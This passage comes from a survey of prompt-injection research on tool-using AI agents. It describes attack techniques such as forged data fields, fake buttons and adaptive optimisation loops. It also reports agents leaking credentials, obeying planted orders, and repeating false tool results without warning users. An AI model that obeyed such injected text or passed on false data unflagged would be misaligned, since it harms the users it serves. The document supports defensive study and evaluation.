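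The host application had a clearer effect than in the MCP study, where most frameworks gave similar results. *INFUSE* replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents that give the model structured tools instead of a bare command line. With the same model, task and attack, 22.4 per cent worked again. Part of that drop would probably have occurred without changing the software, because an attack that succeeds once doesn't always succeed again.

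### Reminding the model whom to obey

A developer who can't retrain a model can still give it stricter instructions. *INFUSE* tested what it calls instructional hardening on five models, using 20 attacks and the tasks where agents were most vulnerable. In this method, the developer puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeats the rule after every command's output. Average attack success fell from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. Marking each output as untrusted data lowered it to 25.7 per cent, and having the model paraphrase each output first lowered it to 41.9 per cent.

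The starting rate is so high because the researchers picked tasks on which attacks worked. The 44-point fall should therefore not be expected elsewhere. For some models, they measured the undefended rate on ten tasks but the hardened rate on only seven. The three missing tasks were among the less vulnerable, so this mismatch probably makes hardening look slightly less effective than it was.

Hardening raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion by 42.4 points, presumably because the attacks had been diverting it from the task, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9 points. The rule also has no exception for instructions the user would want followed, such as a genuine request for the customer's flat number.

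Reminders can also reduce attacks through a tool's outputs without reducing those through its description. In a smaller test on three models, Sakib and colleagues repeated the user's request in the context. Attacks through outputs fell from 18.1 to 10.4 per cent, while attacks through descriptions rose from 51.1 to 54.6 per cent.

Training also lowered attack success on *INFUSE*, but by less than on easier tasks. Meta-SecAlign cut the rate for the 70B Llama model from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent, a fall of about three quarters. Chen and colleagues had measured a fall of almost nine tenths on AgentDojo.

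Explicit refusals contributed very little to these results. In an earlier set of 37,836 *INFUSE* runs, the judge labelled 100 as refusals, and in 98 of these the agent failed to finish the user's task. Some agents had recognised an attack. Others had stopped because they lacked a permission, or because they believed a false rule or error message that the attacker had planted, which may be what the attacker wanted if the aim was to disrupt the work. A count of refusals therefore includes both agents that resisted an attack and agents that an attack had stopped.

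### When the user wants the order followed

In the tests described so far, the model should have ignored every planted order. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IBBench-Light*, tested whether a model can tell from the user's request whether to follow or ignore an order. Each of their 144 records contains a reference code and a short, harmless order, such as to reply with a codeword or do a sum. The record might look like a web page, an email, the output of a lookup tool or a stored memory. Each record is used unchanged in two versions of the test. In one, the user asks the model to follow the order, and in the other, the user asks only for the reference code.

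The main score counts a record only if the model handles both requests correctly:

Paired accuracy = (records answered correctly under both requests) / (all records)

A model that always obeys the record scores zero, and so does one that never obeys it.

The first two columns of figures in the table show the percentage of responses in which the instruction's result appeared anywhere. The last column shows the percentage that gave the exact answer to both requests.

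| Model | Result given when the user wanted it | Result given when the user wanted only the code | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.7 | 10.4 | 67.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 24.3 | 41.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 52.8 | 28.5 | 6.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.6 | 10.4 | 1.4 |

The user's request clearly changed what the models did. Qwen gave the result the instruction called for nine times as often when the user had asked for it. Yet it handled only two thirds of the records correctly both with and without that request, which can't be seen from its average accuracy of 83.7 per cent over single requests.

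Some failures had causes other than a mistake about whom to obey. Some answers contained wrong sums or extra words, and Phi's score depended heavily on which markers the software treated as the end of an answer. When Zhou and colleagues changed those markers and reran Phi, its paired successes rose from 0 to 62 of the 144 records. In a more informative control, SmolLM2 reported the reference code correctly on 11 of 36 records with the instruction present and on all 36 once the researchers removed it, so the instruction was interfering with a reading task the model could otherwise do.

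The four models are small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. All the text was in a single user message, so the models had no tool label to help them, and they only wrote an answer, without using live tools. Because the instructions were harmless, the results can't show whether a model becomes more cautious when obeying would hurt the user. They do show that the correct response can depend entirely on what the user asked, even when the tool's text stays the same.

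### From words to actions

*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models agree to an attack in writing and whether they carry it out. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three Chinese models. In the test of written agreement, the prompt only described the tools, and a judge model decided whether the answer went along with the attack. With no added safety instructions, the models accepted 13.4 per cent of attacks in tool responses, 16.0 per cent of those in other outside content such as documents and web pages, and 20.8 per cent of those in the user's own message.

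Answers accepted attacks from tool responses slightly less often than attacks from other outside content, such as documents, but the tool-response attacks led to evidence of harm more often. Of the 67 answers that accepted an attack from a tool response, 52 contained evidence of harm, such as a leaked secret or a commitment to an unsafe action. For other outside content, it was 15 of 80. These make up 10.4 per cent of all tool-response cases and 3.0 per cent of all other cases. The two groups use different scenarios, however, so the gap may come from what the attackers asked for and not from where they put the attack.

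In the second part, Tian and colleagues gave the models working tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment where they could do no real damage. They matched 12,000 runs to the written answers from the first part, across all kinds of attack and four sets of safety instructions. The sandbox recorded harm in 347 runs. In 291 of these the matching written answer had passed the judge's check, but most answers passed. The sandbox recorded harm in 2.9 per cent of cases where the written answer had passed and 3.1 per cent where it had failed. This doesn't mean that the judge misread the answers, because the model produced the answer and the action in separate runs with different prompts. But a shop that tests its assistant on written answers alone would learn almost nothing about which cases end in harm once the email tool works.

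*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested agents that write and run code. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for orders in the user's message, and the paper concludes that agents blindly trust tools. The results for the two agents tested suggest a simpler cause. In OpenCodeInterpreter, where the rates were 76.5 and 55.5 per cent, the test replaced the model's code with the attacker's and ran it, so the model could not refuse. In Open Interpreter, the model had to read the planted text and write the harmful code itself, and the rates were nearly equal, at 65.5 and 64.7 per cent. Most of the models are also old or small by current standards. The comparison is still a useful warning that some attacks counted as a model's failures never went through the model.

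### Three orders in the lookup's reply

The customer might ask where her parcel is, and the lookup might return her real order along with an attacker's text telling the assistant to write directions for making a weapon. The assistant has two reasons to refuse, because the instruction didn't come from the customer and following it would be harmful. That should make it the easiest kind of instruction to resist, but these benchmarks focus on theft, sabotage and dangerous code, and don't measure how often a model would write the directions.

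The closest evidence comes from Ba and colleagues, who report that agents resisted openly dangerous commands much better than hazards that take technical knowledge to spot. This suggests that refusing a harmful act depends on recognising it. Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker described the harmful program step by step in prose (62.5 per cent) than when the same program was written out as code (48.4 per cent). Those averages cover every kind of attack in the study, including orders from the user.

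The attacker could instead tell the assistant to email the customer's purchase history to a stranger. Sending an email is ordinary, so the assistant's only reason to refuse is where the instruction came from. There is more evidence on this case than on the others, because AgentDojo combines attackers' goals with many user tasks, and the planted instruction often has little to do with the user's request. The rates for tool outputs ranged from zero for GPT-5.4 to more than half for GPT-4.1, so whether the shop can expect a refusal depends mainly on which model it uses.

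An instruction that looks like part of the job is harder to judge. The attacker might write in the reply that the parcel's location will appear once the assistant confirms the customer's address with the courier, and give their own email address as the courier's. Sending an address to a courier is normal, so the assistant has no obviously harmful act to refuse. It could still reject the instruction because it came from the lookup, but the shop wants it to act on some of what the lookup returns, such as the note about the missing flat number. Asking the customer would help only if she knew the courier's real email address.

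*INFUSE* gives examples of this approach working. In one run, GPT-4o-mini received a false message that it had to check some cloud credentials before it could repair a project's cryptography. It read the credentials, copied them into a project file and went back to the repair. GPT-5 often treated planted orders as steps the job required and carried them out alongside the real work. Attacks on it succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs. A customer who received a correct answer to a parcel enquiry would have no reason to suspect an attack.

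Examples like these, and the Arena's many successful attacks that asked for something close to the user's task, make it plausible that models obey an instruction more often when it fits the task, but they don't establish it, because none of these benchmarks varied the fit while keeping the harm the same. A direct test would tell the assistant to send the same address to the same stranger in both cases, wording the instruction once as a step in the delivery enquiry and once as an unrelated errand. It would also need a genuine request from the courier that the assistant ought to follow, to catch models that ignore every instruction.

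## When the tool lies without giving any instruction

An attacker who controls the order lookup can cause harm without giving the assistant any instructions. Suppose a customer's parcel arrives broken, and she asks the assistant to email the warehouse and have a replacement sent to the address on her order. If the lookup returns a stranger's address, the assistant copies it into the email, and the warehouse ships the replacement to the stranger. Or suppose she asks the assistant to chase her refund if it hasn't arrived. If the lookup falsely reports that the payment failed, the assistant emails the accounts team, and the shop may refund her twice.

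Neither reason to refuse applies, since the customer made the request herself and emailing a warehouse is harmless. Limiting the email tool to approved recipients doesn't help either, because the warehouse is one and the damage is in the email's text.

*SPA* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents, describes the same pattern with a bank transfer. The agent carries out the steps the user intended, and the attacker supplies only the account number. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two failures that are easy to confuse. The agent may mistake data for a command, or it may correctly treat the data as data but still be swayed by hostile content in a decision that requires reading it.

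### Passing off a comment as a record

Many more attackers can post a review or a comment than can rewrite a shop's order records. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that such text can pass for a record the tool itself produced. The researchers, from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft, call this attack agent data injection.

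They divide what an agent reads into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data comes from the tool's or the host application's own workings, such as the sender of an email, the number that identifies a button on a web page, or the history of earlier tool calls. Untrusted data is whatever outsiders can write, such as the body of the email. Let M be the model's output, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. The two kinds of injection then differ in where the model behaves as if A had been:

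Instruction injection: M(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ M(I + A, (T, U))

Data injection: M(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ M(I, (T + A, U))

The confusion is possible because a model only estimates where one field of a tool response ends and the next begins. An ordinary program reads the punctuation between fields by fixed rules, so text inside a comment stays inside the comment. If a comment contains something that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, a model may read two records, the second with whatever sender the attacker chose. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, except that the attacker forges a field instead of a speaker. The imitation can work even when it is inaccurate. On GPT-5.2, the wrong punctuation worked about as often as a close copy of the right punctuation when the data had named fields. On web pages, the wrong punctuation worked 20.0 to 53.3 per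 cent of the time, whereas the right punctuation always worked.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions of this attack on real products. In the first, a product review contains a fake button for reading more, which carries the ID number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews clicks it and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. The other two worked on the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the second, a developer asks for the fix that a project's maintainer recommended, and the assistant mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and runs the stranger's command. In the third, the description of a proposed code change includes a forged record of a review, and the assistant approves malicious code that it never read. The demonstrations did not include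 success rates for each product.

The click attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because the browser itself gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. In the researchers' own tests with random identifiers, the attack never succeeded when the attacker had to guess blindly or guessed wrong, but it succeeded 60 to 100 per cent of the time when the attacker had the right identifier.

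### Rates, and defences built for the other attack

To measure how easily models misread structure, the researchers gave six models 157 test cases made from emails, calendars, code discussions and web pages, with questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models gave the attacker's answer 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of the time on data in JSON, a common format of named fields, and 33.3 to 100 per cent of the time on web pages. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of any model in Gray Swan's Arena, but its strong resistance to planted instructions did not carry over to forged fields. Its rate on JSON was 34.3 per cent, not far below GPT-5-mini's 40.3. All six models now have successors, which may do better.

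In a further test, GPT-5.2 ran as an agent on AgentDojo. With no added defence, the benchmark's existing 935 instruction attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and 108 new data attacks 49.1 per cent of the time. Part of that gap may exist because developers have had time to train against the public benchmark's attacks but had never seen the new ones. Defences designed to stop planted instructions did little to close the gap.

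| Added defence | Success of data injection, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| A filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0 |
| A second model that checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4 |
| A plan fixed before the agent reads outside data | 40.7 |
| Random suffixes on the names of trusted fields | 28.7 |

The filter caught none of the 108 data attacks, though it caught about a third of the instruction attacks. The second model let 94 of the 108 through because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a human, but identified the injected data as the problem in only one. Random suffixes helped most when the task depended on one particular field, and less when the agent added up a whole list, because a forged transaction still counted towards the total. One design that tracks where data came from stopped every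 attack, but it completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the undefended agent.

Asking the user for approval didn't protect the products either. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element, but didn't tell the user which one or why. The coding assistants showed their reasoning before running a command, but that reasoning relied on the forged record, so a developer would read that the maintainer had recommended the fix and approve it. Someone who checked the original page would probably notice the forgery, but then the assistant would have saved them little work.

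The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed to the researchers that the attack was valid. Choi told the outlet that his team had not heard of any shipped or planned fix. The outlet knew of no public reports of the attack being used outside research.

Throughout this work, the tools were not compromised, and the attacker could write only in fields open to outsiders. A compromised lookup is a harder case. If somebody has altered the order database, the stranger's address appears in the real address field, so the model has no forged field to detect. A design that tracks where data came from would also let the address through if its rules treat that field as trustworthy.

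### Whether models believe false results

The harm a false record causes depends on whether the model accepts it. Earlier research on knowledge conflicts studied this by giving a model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to agents that call tools themselves.

They tested 14 models with a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. They let each tool produce its normal result and changed only the part that mattered to the answer. In search, for example, the name of a former German chancellor replaced the current one, and another model rewrote the results so that the false name fitted the surrounding text. Two rates measure the effect:

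Adoption rate = (answers that repeat the false content) / (cases in which the false content reached the model)

Override rate = the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool

The averages, in per cent, were as follows.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by a second model | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
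| Code for arithmetic | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

People give models a search tool so that newer information can replace what they learned in training, so a high adoption rate is not a fault in itself. The override rate is more worrying, particularly for facts that never change. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. False results displaced correct answers on unchanging facts like this one 53.9 per cent of the time.

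Four stronger models did somewhat better in a smaller test of 90 search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer between 48.9 and 59.3 per cent of the time, and their override rates were between 33.3 and 40.0 per cent. With so few questions the override rates are imprecise (Sonnet 5's could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 55 per cent), so the test can't rank the four. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did much worse here than against Shaikh and Montaruli's malicious server, where each gave in to fewer than 2 per cent of attacks.

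The models were less likely to adopt implausible lies. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to an unrelated question, average adoption fell to 12.6 per cent. In arithmetic, models adopted 56.3 per cent of wrong results that kept the correct sign and 14.7 per cent of those that reversed it. An attacker can avoid most of this resistance by choosing a plausible lie. Tone also affects how often a lie misleads models. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 ten search results, some of them false, and asked for a verdict on a factual claim. False passages in the flat style of a news agency misled the models 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for formal, citation-heavy passages and 36.9 per cent for rumours. When one passage in ten was false, 40.2 per cent of the verdicts the models gave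 were wrong, compared with 7.9 per cent when the results were clean.

Yang and colleagues also moved the same false content from the tool's response to the user's message. This made almost no difference to adoption for search. For arithmetic, models adopted the false result 40.2 per cent of the time when it came from the tool and 1.8 per cent when the user supplied it. That fits Gros and Gleave's suggestion that models treat tools as a source of truth, but the prompt had also told the models to use the code tool, which may explain part of the gap.

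### Noticing without correcting

A model that spots a false result may still pass it on. Yang and colleagues had access to the full reasoning of two Qwen models, and examined the arithmetic runs in which these models gave the false answer. The reasoning mentioned a problem with the tool's result in 87.9 per cent of one model's runs and 96.0 per cent of the other's, and stated the correct value in 73.0 and 64.2 per cent respectively. Across the search and arithmetic runs of all the models tested, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that repeated false content warned the user. Excluding Meta's Muse Glimmer, which gave most of those warnings, the figure was 1.5 per cent.

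Reasoning helps somewhat. The versions of the two Qwen models that reason before answering adopted plausible false results less often with all three tools. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied accidental tool faults in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* and found that removing the reasoning step made confident false answers 8.3 percentage points more common.

Believing false information from a tool can also weaken a model's refusal to do something harmful. *Tool-Mediated Belief Injection*, a paper from the security company AIM Intelligence, describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4, without tools, declined to discuss unproven allegations against a public figure. The company then gave it a search tool that returned invented witness statements and court documents. Over several turns, the model went from caution to drafting an article that presented the allegations as credible, building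 on falsehoods it had accepted earlier. In a related test, the user's questions were ordinary, such as asking to hear more. The company gives no success rates, and its comparison changed the evidence, the tools and the length of the conversation all at once. The paper is still useful for understanding content-based refusals, because whether writing about an accusation is defamation or reporting may depend on facts the model gets from its tools.

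### What a model can and cannot check

A model can check the chancellor's name or a sum against its own knowledge or working, but it can check other claims only against other sources. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles about fictional people and organisations, and removed any question that GPT-5 could answer from memory. True statements appeared in several independent articles. When Shah and Ozgur placed one false article at the top of the first search's results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent. It could have searched again, with up to 100 rounds of tool use, but the agents tested rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers.

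A private order status is worse still, because the lookup may be the assistant's only source. Suppose one customer's refund really failed, while another's went through but an attacker changed the record to "failed". If everything else in the context is the same, the model receives identical text in both cases and can't treat them differently except by chance. A model that doubted both records would be useless to the first customer, but the better it serves her, the more readily it will mislead the second. Better alignment can't fix this, because the model doesn't receive the information it needs to tell the two cases apart.

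An attacker may make a mistake, such as dating a refund before the order, and a careful model could notice. How models handle accidental faults suggests how much care to expect. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 requests for records from internal systems and made every tool response unusable. When the response carried an error status, the models never gave a dishonest answer, meaning a value the response couldn't support or an invented excuse. When it carried the status "ok" with a stale, cut-off or garbled value, up to 45.3 per cent of answers were dishonest. The models evidently relied on the status label, which an attacker who controls the tool's response can also set.

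### Cross-checks, second sources and signatures

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to check the tool's results, which Yang and colleagues tried on six models. Telling the models to compare results with prior knowledge cut adoption of false search results from 75.4 to 67.6 per cent, but also cut accuracy with honest results from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent. Telling them to verify conflicting results through further tool calls cut adoption to 70.0 per cent without reducing accuracy. Labelling results as low-reliability cut adoption to 70.3 per cent. Verification helped more with arithmetic, which a model can work out for itself, cutting adoption from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent.

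Training worked no better than the prompts. The researchers used preference optimisation, the method behind SecAlign, to train three models to favour answers that resisted false results. This reduced adoption of false results by at most 4.7 percentage points, whereas SecAlign had cut obedience to planted instructions to a few per cent. The difference is understandable, because a model can learn to ignore instructions in a tool response, but no such rule works for facts, most of which it should believe.

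Calling the lookup again won't help if the attacker controls it, because it can repeat the same false address. The second source must be outside the attacker's control, and Shah and Ozgur's results suggest that a program, rather than the model, should make the comparison. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) proposes fixed checks in ordinary code that run before an agent changes a record. In the airline-service tasks it studied, 78 per cent of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. Those failures were the agent's own breaches of policy, with no attacker involved, but the shop could use the same kind of check. Before sending the email to the warehouse, the host application could compare the address in it with the one in the customer's account and hold the email if they differ.

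That works only if the shop stores the two records separately, so that someone who altered the order couldn't also alter the account. It also causes problems when the records differ for a good reason, such as when the customer has ordered a gift for a friend. The host application could then ask her to type the address herself. Asking her to confirm the address the lookup returned would be a weaker check, though she is more likely to notice a wrong address for her own home than for a seller.

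A digital signature can show that a record hasn't changed since it was signed. The holder of a secret key computes the signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the order database signed each record and the host application checked the signature, a malicious lookup server could no longer swap the address undetected. It could still replay an old record with a valid signature, so the signature must also cover the order number and the time. A signature also doesn't show that a record is true, since a database that an attacker has already altered will sign the false address. Errico and colleagues recommend tracking provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, across an agent's whole workflow, but this doesn't establish whether the data is true either.

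| How the false address gets in | Random field names | Signed order records | Separate account record, compared by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gift message imitates an address field | Often prevent the misreading | Help only if a program, not the model, reads the address | Catches it |
| A malicious server changes the reply | No help | Catch it | Catches it |
| An attacker has altered the order database | No help | No help | Catches it if the account record is intact |

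### A server that doesn't need the model

All of these checks concern what a tool returns. The unofficial Postmark email server that Errico and colleagues describe, discovered in September 2025, did its damage through what it sent, by adding the attackers as a hidden recipient of every email.

If the shop had used that server, the customer's message would have reached the right person with the right contents. The model would have written a correct call and been told, truthfully, that the email was sent. The extra recipient would never have appeared in the context, so the model would have had nothing to refuse. Comparing addresses before the call wouldn't have revealed it either, because the address in the call would have been correct.

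The shop would have to control the server itself by reviewing its code, running only the reviewed version, and monitoring where it sends data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped existing defences for the Model Context Protocol and found that they mostly focus on individual tools, with persistent gaps in the host application, the network and the supply chain that delivers servers to users.

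## What a low success rate is worth against a persistent attacker

An attacker who does need the model's cooperation can keep asking for it. Suppose the shop plants orders in its own lookup's replies and finds that one in 200 works. That is 0.5 per cent, the rate Claude Opus 4.5 had in the Arena. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, then:

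P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.5 per cent, the attacker has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and needs 139 for a better than even chance. At 8.5 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the Arena, the attacker needs only 8. Choosing the more resistant model therefore forces the attacker to make about 131 more attempts to reach the same odds.

An attacker who uses gift messages has to place an order for each attempt, while one who controls a compromised server gets a new attempt every time the assistant calls it. If the shop makes 1,000 lookups a day, the expected number of successes is np, or five a day. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as 0.5 per cent is the true average success rate for those calls. But the shop estimated p from attacks it chose itself, and the attacker will choose others.

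### Attacks that respond to the defence

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written before the defence existed. Developers can score well on it by training against those attacks or similar ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on how the particular defence behaves.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks all repeat the same loop: propose some text, score how close it came to working, then keep and revise the best attempts. One version uses the model's weights to calculate which changes of wording would help, another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, a third has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, and the fourth uses human attackers. The researchers assumed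 that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power.

| How the defence works | Success of the automated adaptive attack, per cent |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting 99; RPO 98; Prompt Sandwiching 95 |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers 100; StruQ 100; Meta-SecAlign 96 |
| A separate filter | PromptGuard 94; Protect AI 90; Model Armor 90; PIGuard 71 |
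| A hidden check for hijacking | MELON 95, if the attacker knows the defence; Data Sentinel over 80 |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers address a different problem, jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. StruQ's test only measured whether the model would print a fixed phrase. Meta-SecAlign's result is the most relevant to the shop because it comes from an agent with tools.

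For that test, the researchers ran their search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries per case. They tested it against four models with no external defences and compared it with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

| Model | Fixed attack, per cent | Search, per cent | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 | 100 | 14 |
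| Meta-SecAlign, trained from that Llama model | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 75 | 58 |

The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded. On the fixed attack, Meta-SecAlign's training seems to have cut the risk to a seventh. Against the search, it raised the median number of queries needed for a break from 14 to 37, a real but much smaller gain. GPT-5 Mini's result is a bigger problem for fixed tests. With p = 0, the formula gives a risk of zero however long the attacker keeps trying, yet the search broke three quarters of the cases.

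After every attempt, the search saw the assistant's output and, against some filters, the filter's confidence score. A stranger writing a gift message would see neither. However, people did better than the search in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, which had more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They report that participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the participants together broke all of them, the best individual broke 75 per cent and the search broke 69 per cent.

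Most of the participants' submissions failed. On one office task with GPT-5 Mini and no added defence, only 0.2 per cent worked. A developer could truthfully publish that number even though people had broken the task. A few settings are even listed at 0.0 per cent, perhaps because of rounding or because those counts also required the assistant to finish the user's task.

Of the three trained defences, Meta-SecAlign has been tested the most since. It resisted most of the untuned attacks in *INFUSE*, but the Arena's participants could adapt their attacks and found many that worked on a SecAlign-trained model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable retest of StruQ or Circuit Breakers. Google saw a milder version of the same effect when it retested Gemini 2.0. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

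### Training against a better attacker

Nasr and colleagues allow that training can help. They point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave meaningful protection only when the attacks were optimised against the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training. OpenAI's recent training follows this approach.

Training on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tested both versions on 40 tasks with three attacks that were new to both. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The gap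 is small in absolute terms, but the version trained on more attacks did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. If so, a vendor that claims to have tested "thousands of attacks" might have tested only a handful of different ones.

The same researchers then built PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking model for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo again made the defence look much stronger than it was. They succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. That is far better than Meta-SecAlign's 96 per cent, although the models and attackers differ too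 much for a direct comparison.

### What the latest models score

OpenAI dropped two older fixed injection tests from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Those scores were limited evidence of security. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI reported that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, and that its previous models were highly vulnerable to an attacker it had trained itself.

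On OpenAI's newer test, which uses that attacker, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell eighteenfold to 0.21 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 330 attempts. But OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach it used for the test, so an attacker who works differently may do better.

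Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks from its competitions. It estimated an 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5 per cent in the Arena was for a single attempt. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, so the estimate doesn't show how the model would perform without safeguards.

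Anthropic reports a lower attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security gives the rate as 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Sol scored 20.0 per cent on that benchmark and 27.0 per cent in Astra's test, so Opus 5's 2.0 per cent can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5 per cent.

Gray Swan has since published results under its own name in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on the tracker's injection test, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, reached 94.3 per cent. In *FrontierBreach*, the security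 company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. It also calls its benchmark the only known one to succeed against Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5 per cent.

Some of the lowest attack success rates were measured with protective software around the model. VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without Anthropic's safeguards, and in 2.09 per cent with them. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success by attempt 10 without the safeguards and by attempt 33 with them. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat gives a success rate after 200 attempts of 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment,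 none of 200 attempts on that model succeeded.

### How much a zero proves

Even when every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If n independent attempts all fail, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. The test also ran in Anthropic's own software, which may have contributed to the result.

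How similar the tested attacks are to real ones matters more than the sample size. Claude Code has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode's resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and had no successes. Treating all 720 runs as independent, which is generous, would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4 per cent.

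Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried an attack designed for the product and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, on a small sample. He set up a website so that the model's routine steps in summarising it ended with the model running his code, without ever telling the model to do anything harmful. The 0.4 per cent limit applied only to attacks like the 72 in the test, and his was a different kind.

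### Whether one attempt is like the next

The cumulative formula can also be checked against tests that report both single and repeated attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, and all rates are percentages.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7 | 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |
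| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | over 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, and by a wide margin when there are many attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easier ones succeed early, and further attempts on the harder ones mostly fail.

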